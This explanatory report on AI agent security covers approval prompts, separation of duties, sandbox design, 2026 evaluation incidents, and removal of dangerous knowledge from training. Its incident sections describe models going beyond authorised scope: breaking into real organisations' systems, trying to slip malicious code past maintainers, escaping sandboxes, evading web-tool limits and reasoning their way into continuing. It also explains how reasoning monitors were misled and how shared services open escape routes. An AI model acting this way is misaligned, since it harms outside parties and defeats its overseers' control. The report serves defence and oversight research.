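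Expertise helps people resist wrong suggestions from an AI system, but experts can still be misled. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings suggested by a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust it.

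Other studies found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and military cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often erred by rejecting good advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence of bias was weaker where experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, and the survey suggests that many other participants had little incentive to check.

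An accounts manager who is responsible for the company's money may therefore review payments more carefully than a paid tester reviews commands. That advantage could shrink if the manager has hundreds of requests to review, or if a highly capable system argues for them persuasively.

### Requiring two parties to act

Approval is one form of separation of duties, the rule that a sensitive task must involve two or more parties. This rule applies Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle to the way an organisation divides its work. Clark and Wilson brought it into computer security from commercial practice in 1987.

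The parties must be independent. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a paper from a security vendor, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that a second component adds no separation if one party can change its rules, supply all its inputs, switch it off or bypass it. Suppose a second program has to confirm each of the office assistant's payments. If the assistant can edit that program's settings, it can still make payments on its own.

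In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how many parties a system requires to produce an outcome. They start with a fixed list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder. For each outcome, they look for every group of participants that can bring it about and has no unnecessary members. A participant, or "principal", may be a person or a model. For example, the group needed to pay a client has one member if a case handler can act alone, and two if a reviewer must approve the payment.

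Let n be the number of outcomes on the list, X the set of outcomes the system can bring about, and m(x) the size of the smallest group that can bring about outcome x. The framework has three measures:

- System authority is the share of outcomes within the system's reach: v = |X| / n.
- Authority separation is the average number of participants an outcome requires: m̄ = Σ m(x) / |X|, summed over X.
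- Principal authority is how much one participant p can bring about: a(p) = (1/n) Σ 1/d(p, x), summed over the whole list. Here d(p, x) is the size of the smallest such group that includes p. If there is no such group, the outcome adds nothing.

A participant thus scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, and 1/3 if it needs two.

### What AuthorityLens found in coding agents

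Chen and colleagues applied these measures to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenCode, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Their list of 599 outcomes covered files, networks, accounts, databases and other resources. The table shows eight of the configurations.

| Configuration | Outcomes within reach | Average participants required | Main agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks the user | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
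| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini, default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini, default with model review | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini, "Yolo" mode | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini, "Yolo" mode with model review | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 |

When Codex asks the user, the main agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user's approval. Its authority is (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764. Switching to full access mainly changes who decides, since it adds only two outcomes but removes the need for approval from the 279 that needed it.

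Names of modes can be misleading. OpenCode's plan mode blocks the usual editing tool but leaves other ways to change files, so the agent can do exactly as much on its own as it can in build mode. Gemini's plan mode also removes those other ways, so the agent can reach only 76 outcomes.

Adding an agent divides authority only if its participation is necessary. Codex can start further agents with the same permissions, and each also scores 0.764. The first agent's score does not fall, because it can still do everything it could before. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. In OpenCode, even a sub-agent meant for exploring code can bring about all 537 outcomes alone. By contrast, Gemini's model review makes nearly every action depend on the reviewer's agreement. In "Yolo" mode, this review cuts the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468.

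The same distinction applies to the office assistant. If the company adds a second agent that can also pay invoices, an attacker can target either agent and needs to deceive only one. If both agents must agree to a payment, the attacker has to deceive both.

The figures apply to particular versions of these products and weight all outcomes equally, so reading a harmless file could count as much as deleting a database. They show which outcomes are possible but not how often they occur. The team also found that some commands in Codex and OpenCode could run without the intended review, although a sandbox kept Codex's agent from acting on its own outside its workspace.

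AuthorityLens also counts every reviewer as a full participant, even a careless one. But if the manager approves whatever appears on the screen, the assistant has authority, as Miller and Shapiro define it, over everything the manager can approve. AuthorityLens would still report that two parties must act.

### Few prompts or many

The main advantages of approval are that it identifies who accepted an action and lets a reviewer stop an action before it takes effect. Even with the least informative prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers refused 45% of unsafe requests, which an agent running without checks might have carried out.

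One argument against frequent approval prompts is that they become a formality. A person is then recorded as having made a decision they did not really make, and the company may trust a safeguard that hardly works. The number of actions to approve makes this likely. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer.

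Defenders of approval can reply that prompts should be few and limited to irreversible actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that always blocks some dangerous actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could reverse them. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls from its customers' software, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At ten actions per instruction, that would mean about one prompt for every 12 instructions. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples and a model judged which actions were irreversible.

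Fewer prompts may not be enough. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Reviewers would also need an explanation of the consequences and time to consider them. Sorting actions by reversibility can miss harm that builds up through small steps, such as copying invoice rows into a file that the agent later sends. It also requires someone to classify the actions correctly.

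A system can also ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may concern quality more than safety, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. Approving a plan limits an agent only if software enforces the plan, as CaMeL does.

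In practice, the main alternative to repeated prompts is often an automated reviewer over which users have little or no control. Michael and Roesner (2026) found this in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. When Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer, it wrote in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the reviewer was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The company still advises users to check major changes to live systems themselves.

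Operators can also reduce the number of approval prompts by limiting what an agent's code can reach. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts when Claude Code automatically approved actions inside a sandbox. The safety of the actions people are no longer asked to approve then depends on the sandbox.

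## What does a sandbox guarantee, and what did the incidents of 2026 show?

The office assistant might write and run a short program, for instance to add up a month's invoices. If the harness runs that program in a sandbox, the program can use only the files and connections the company has provided, so nobody has to approve each step.

### What a sandbox limits

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model requests, such as editing a presentation. A sandbox can limit access to files, other running programs, networks and credentials.

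| Limit | How it works | For the program that adds up invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The code sees only the folders that the operator shares with it | A copy of the month's invoices, but not the payroll |
| Processes | The code cannot inspect or stop programs outside the sandbox | No way to interfere with the accounting software |
| Network | Rules that the code cannot change allow connections only to listed addresses, or to none | No connections |
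| Credentials | Passwords and keys stay outside, where other software uses them on the agent's behalf | No bank key, because the payment tool keeps it |

A gap in one limit can let the program get around another. If the program cannot open the payroll file but can reach the payroll server, it may get the same figures there. If someone leaves the bank key in a shared folder and the network rules allow connections to the bank, the program can bypass the payment tool and its $5,000 cap.

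The guarantee therefore holds only if the isolating software has no exploitable flaw and the operator has configured it as intended. Under those conditions, code in the sandbox can affect the outside world only through the openings the operator allows, whatever the model knows or is trying to do. But a more able model is more likely to find a flaw or a configuration mistake.

The guarantee also covers only what runs inside the sandbox, so it does not cover messages sent through the mail tool, which the harness runs elsewhere. The limits on files and processes mainly protect the operator's own systems, and protection for everyone else depends largely on the network rules.

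### Containers, virtual machines and shared services

Operators usually build sandboxes from containers or virtual machines. These differ mainly in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs in a container share the host machine's kernel. The kernel gives each container its own view of files, processes and networks, but a flaw in the kernel could let code in one container reach the host and its other containers.

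A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. Code that takes control of this kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and would usually need another flaw, in the hypervisor or the simulated devices, to get out. Virtual machines are therefore generally the stronger barrier, though they tend to use more memory and start more slowly.

iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a blog post by a practitioner who works with Linux containers, puts it bluntly: containers "don't contain", because kernels have vulnerabilities. The post adds that agents are already good at finding routes that combine several vulnerabilities. If so, operators should take less comfort from the fact that an attacker would need two flaws instead of one.

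Stronger isolation does not block traffic that the configuration allows. OpenAI disabled internet access for some tasks but let the sandboxes connect to a package manager, a service that supplies software components. That service had its own internet access to download them.

A service like this is part of the boundary, because it has permissions that the code in the sandbox lacks. If the code can misuse the service, it can cause effects that its network rules forbid, just as the user of Hardy's compiler got it to overwrite the billing file. Sandboxes that can write to the same service can also use it to pass messages to one another. Under Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only trusted or confined programs, an operator has to check every shared service as carefully as the sandbox.

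A shared folder can also connect a sandbox to the outside. Suppose the office assistant's program has no network access but can save files to a folder, and another program emails the folder's contents to suppliers every Friday. The assistant can then send information out of the sandbox once a week, even though the sandbox's network settings show no connection.

### Internet access wider than its purpose

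In 2026, AI agents acted against outside people and organisations during several cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Before a model's release, developers and institutes run such tests to learn what it can do.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran one challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker could. They also switched off the developers' classifiers, automatic filters that block dangerous activity.

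In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did such things in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or about 3%. These rates come from one challenge under unusual conditions, so they are weak evidence of how often either model would behave this way elsewhere.

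No agent left the sandbox or tried to. The virtual machines protected AISI's other systems, as intended. The failure was that the agents' permission was wider than their authorised scope. AISI wanted them to download tools, but the network rules also let them contact strangers, and nobody had told them not to. The maintainer was in much the same position as the clerk in the office example.

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to an error in some of the prompts, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI also says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

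Detection was also slow. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security software did not flag unusual traffic until 28 July. The team had no monitor on the evaluation itself, though it stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

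Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a different failure. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had left them online because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after an incident at OpenAI.

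In six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the worst case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of the report had not detected anything.

The connection was open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. A stronger virtual machine would have made no difference. Testing the connection before the runs began could have exposed the mistake.

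In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Runs | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort the task |
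| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Kept concluding that the environment was simulated, and continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | First concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. In September, it withdrew that judgement. Anthropic had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs, and it now also blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

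The new view came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through a recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded more to evidence about permission, and it attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

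The false statement in the prompt still gave the models a reason to treat whatever they found as part of the game, and none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

### Restrictions with a way round them

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases, some of them on websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real site, worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool, and exploited a basic software flaw. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier incidents.

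These cases do not all have the same cause. When Claude submitted the form, its web access allowed an action that nobody had intended. When it got around the limits of its web tool, a restriction existed but covered only some of the routes to the same pages, which is a failure of what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access removes the need to decide in advance which pages and forms are safe, but it does not help an agent whose job requires the live web.

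### A boundary that broke

In July 2026, models being tested at OpenAI got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and from one another. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the package manager it shared with the outside had flaws nobody knew about. Such a failure is harder to prevent than an open connection, because an operator cannot check for a flaw that no one has found. An operator can still design the sandbox so that one flaw is not enough to escape it, and watch for signs that something has gone wrong.

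OpenAI had such signs in late May, when an internal team saw instances of disallowed internet access, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those instances were. On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of credentials led to the discovery of the wider activity. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not applied them to these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

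A model had already escaped from a sandbox that spring. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to try to leave a restricted environment. The model succeeded, which showed that it could escape, but it then published details of what it had done without being asked.

### How much the incidents prove

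The test conditions made such incidents more likely. The tasks called for hacking, and the models lacked many of the safeguards that ordinary customers' models have. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it offers to the public, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

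Many of the tasks were also very hard, and some may have been impossible. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent that cannot finish a task by the intended route, and does not give up, will keep looking for another.

The events are few. Anthropic found seven runs across an initial set of roughly 141,000 transcripts and a smaller set it had missed, and AISI found ten in 122. The rates are not comparable, because AISI's agents all had open internet access and most of Anthropic's probably did not. AISI also could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

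Not knowing what a model believed does not necessarily excuse what it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other developers' models, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

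An operator cannot assume that the next model will be more restrained than the last, because the evidence on newer models is mixed. In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured challenge, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra overstepped more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI switched off the classifiers for that test too.

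### Several layers instead of one

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that was wrong, nothing else stopped the models. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

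- **Isolation.** The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. Testers verify this before every evaluation.
- **A trial escape.** Before the real runs, the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
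- **Solvable tasks.** Testers confirm that a solution exists within the intended scope.
- **Stated scope.** Every prompt specifies which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a person to any violation and ends the run.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the configuration is wrong, the claim is false and may mislead the model about everything else it sees. The instruction still applies, though like any text in a prompt, it cannot replace an enforced rule.

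Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tested several monitors on records of its incidents, those that could block actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A record of network traffic would have shown the connections regardless of what the model wrote about them.

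The reviews suggest that misconfiguration may be a more common problem than broken barriers. In recent internal evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources it was not supposed to reach. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation.

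OpenAI is separating its systems so that compromising a single task or supporting service is not enough to give access to the internet. It also requires staff who receive the most severe alerts to be ready to stop the activity. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is also giving its simulated networks the detailed network controls that all its other evaluations already had.

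In October, AISI (2026) set the standard that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic says that a model should behave well even when the other layers fail. The two demands are compatible, and an operator who plans for both will not leave a connection open just because the model behaves well.

Stricter isolation makes tests less realistic. A real attacker has the internet, so testing a model without it may understate how dangerous the model is. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests while it looked for a balance between isolation and realism. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute had put tighter network controls, live monitoring and a review of its test designs in place by 1 October, and was able to resume most of its evaluations.

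## Can dangerous knowledge be removed, or kept for vetted users?

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can reach, but no limit on tools would stop a model from telling someone how to make a weapon. Developers can keep such knowledge out of the model, a form of what Bostrom calls "stunting", or leave it in and choose who may use the model.

Most developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals give little protection in an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, have consistently undone earlier safeguards. They tested whether leaving the dangerous material out of a model's training data would take more fine-tuning to undo.

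### How a filter finds the text to leave out

The team chose biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need to know, rather than real weapons information. This biology also already had a public test, WMDP-Bio.

The filter had two stages. The first searched the training data for keywords that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained too few keywords to need further checking and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the rest, separating the unwanted topics from ordinary biology. Because it processed so few documents, it used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

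The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the main phase of training, it skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keywords had flagged, 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final phase, it again dropped every flagged document (9.4%) for one version of the model, but only those the classifier rejected (5.0%) for another.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of finding information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in training data. The cheapest to run searched for a list of sensitive names. The most accurate used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document against a written description of what to exclude. Its F1 score, which is higher when a filter catches more harmful documents and flags fewer harmless ones, was 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller model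 trained for the job scored 0.94. The team used the smaller model because Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set.

The F1 scores were a poor guide to how well the filters worked. When the team combined the small model with Sonnet in a two-step filter, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The scores may have misled because the team tested the filters on documents written by a language model, which differ from the real pages in a training set. A developer therefore has to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter worked.

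### What the filtered models knew

Chen and her colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, one with the filter and one without. They then gave both models multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. The filter cut the score from 33.7% to 30.8%. A model that guessed would score 25%, so the share of the original advantage over guessing that remained was:

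(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter removed about a third of the measured knowledge. At the setting the team chose, it caused no significant loss in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, code or prose. A stricter setting would remove more, but performance in chemistry and biology would drop first. Since the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, the result is weak evidence about models that know far more.

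O'Brien and colleagues found that a program can get 46% right on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, by always picking the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology. They made two stricter versions of the test. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other presents each answer separately and measures the probability the model assigns to it.

The filtered models scored about as well as chance when the test presented each answer separately. They scored above chance when they could see all the options together, but still below the unfiltered model. The team saw no loss in subjects outside biology. These models had 6.9 billion parameters and modest training, so they were much weaker than the leading models of the time.

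Filtering individual tokens out of training data, instead of whole documents, might remove less of the useful text. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, describes a test of this method that used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With the filter, models with 1.8 billion parameters needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount of medicine, but they kept their abilities in related fields.

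Filtering appears to work better on facts than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works better on scientific facts because they are precise and appear in a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude, or willing to help with a crime, without any precise knowledge.

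### Further training and supplied documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the filter would hold in an open-weight model by training their filtered models on the subject it had removed. The models withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after the original training could.

The researchers compared the filter with circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. Circuit breaking soon failed when they trained the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident.

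Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle in itself, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and running it longer would cost little. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training material would be harder to get. The WMDP collections and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and producing truly hazardous material would require rarer expertise. Nobody has established how much of this material an attacker would need.

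The filter gave no protection when the prompt supplied the missing facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but models with circuit breaking often could not answer even then, so the two methods complement each other. No defence in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

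An agent with a search tool can fetch documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tool could find them too, so the model would add little. That reply is strongest for simple facts. Their questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so good scores show that a filtered model can answer from an abstract, but not whether it can combine many technical papers into a plan. A more capable model might do that for someone who couldn't do it alone.

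O'Brien has since warned on the discussion site LessWrong against treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve, because it works only if models also can't reason about the filtered material when someone supplies it.

### Unlearning

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to exclude before training, and retraining a large model is very expensive. Unlearning starts from a finished model and a collection of text that shows what the model should forget. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider unlearning successful if the model no longer shows the chosen knowledge and does as well as before on everything else.

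| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text | Can damage unrelated knowledge |
| Task vectors | Trains a copy on the unwanted text, then subtracts what the copy gained | Depends heavily on the settings |
| Representation misdirection | Pushes the model's internal signals for the subject towards noise | Fine-tuning can restore the knowledge |
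| Model editing | Alters the parts most closely linked to the knowledge | The right parts are hard to find |
| Training on curated data | Teaches refusals or harmless substitutes | Somebody has to write the new data |

Let M(y | x) be the probability that a model gives to text y after input x. Ordinary training lowers the loss, −log M(y | x), so that the text becomes more probable. Gradient ascent raises the loss on unwanted text to make it less probable. This also disturbs other knowledge that depends on the same parameters, so researchers usually add a second objective that keeps the model's other behaviour close to what it was.

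For task vectors, let θ be the parameters of the original model and θ<sub>f</sub> those of the copy trained on the unwanted text. In the simplest form, the new parameters are:

θ′ = θ − (θ<sub>f</sub> − θ)

These methods tend to hide knowledge rather than delete it. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which models quickly recovered what they had supposedly forgotten, in some cases after fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless, unrelated text. They also cite a finding that much of the effect of representation misdirection came from noise that appeared when the model detected the subject, and that the underlying knowledge may have remained.

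This makes it hard to verify that unlearning has worked. A test can show that a model no longer answers certain questions, but the model may still reveal the same knowledge if someone rewords the questions or modifies the model. Barez and colleagues want evaluators to actively try to recover the knowledge. They consider unlearning most promising for privacy, where the aim is to remove the influence of identifiable records, such as one person's data.

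Dangerous abilities seldom correspond to a list of records that can be deleted. A model that has forgotten a software attack may rebuild it from basic programming concepts that it needs for ordinary work. Removing knowledge can also weaken a safeguard, because a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to notice one in the code it is writing. Barez and colleagues conclude that dual-use knowledge, which has both good and harmful uses, calls for access control that depends on the context. For example, a security team needs details of a weakness that other people could use to cause harm.

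### Putting knowledge in a part that can come out

Another approach prepares for removal during training. In ordinary training, any document can change any parameter, so knowledge of one subject ends up spread through the model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling which parameters each document can change. The developer reserves part of the model for a chosen subject and lets documents on that subject change only that part. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part.

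The researchers found that this method could confine an ability even when they had labelled only some of the relevant data. That is an advantage over filtering, where the whole model learns from any document the filter misses. The method also lets a developer produce two versions from a single training run, one with the reserved part for approved users and one without it for everyone else.

Keeping dangerous knowledge in a reserved part of a model has the same difficulty with supplied documents as filtering does, and it depends on the subject being separable from the model's other knowledge. A reserved part for a particular branch of virology is easier to imagine than one for hacking, because hacking relies on the same understanding of code that makes a model a good programmer.

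### A skill that came with general ability

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, faced that problem in 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to publish the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

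| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of how its new model gained hacking skill. Moonshot had not set out to train this skill. It grew as the company trained the model more on many kinds of task, and Moonshot traced it to security material in the general data and security exercises among the practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding work. Without the removal, the model would have gained 57.2 points on its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

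Finding a flaw in a program and repairing it both require a model to read unfamiliar code, work out how it can go wrong and test its ideas. A developer who wants a good coding agent will train these skills, so removing examples of attacks from the training data leaves most of the model's ability to find flaws in place.

The comparison is still only a partial test of data filtering. Moonshot removed material only from the later stages of training, and the model was built on the same base as Kimi K3, so it may have kept whatever security knowledge K3 had learned earlier. The test also supplied much of the information the model needed, including the program's source code and a short hint, so it measured skill more than memory. Removing the material might have made a larger difference in a test that required obscure facts.

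Together with *Deep Ignorance*, the result suggests that filtering suits subjects where the danger depends on specialised facts that most users never need. It suits hacking poorly, for much the same reason that it would be a poor idea to remove the office assistant's knowledge of bank transfers. For subjects like hacking, a developer has to consider who is using the model.

### Keeping the model and choosing its users

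Because filtered models can use documents supplied to them, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter dual-use facts out of a model, store them in a database, and let the model consult it only for trusted users. The separation would then depend on an access list for the database, a long-established tool in computer security. This would work only if the provider kept control of the model, because anyone else who controlled it could supply similar documents.

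Shevlane (2022) coined the term "structured access" for the general arrangement in which a developer keeps a model and lets other people use it through a controlled interface, instead of publishing it. The aim is to make the safe uses widely available without spreading the dangerous ones. The developer must therefore restrict how people use the system and prevent them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying it.

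Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, where software can check who is asking, refuse some requests and keep a record. This applies the security principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked, to the questions people ask a model. The developer can also tighten the rules or withdraw somebody's access later. The developer can't do any of this once people have downloaded the weights and run the model themselves.

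Restricting access to vetted users also fails if somebody steals the model weights. Anthropic says its Mythos models are capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. In 2026 it reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

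### Tiers of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software, a programme it called Project Glasswing. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with additional safeguards. By late summer, access to the company's strongest models fell into roughly these tiers:

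| Model | Who can use it | Safeguards on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The general public | Classifiers check requests and answers as they happen |
| Models before release | Outside testers and some early partners | Reduced, so that testers can measure the model's full ability |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected partners | None |

The classifiers block work such as developing malware or writing code to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. This limits the help an attacker can get from those requests to what the weaker model can offer, and a user with an innocent question may still get a useful reply.

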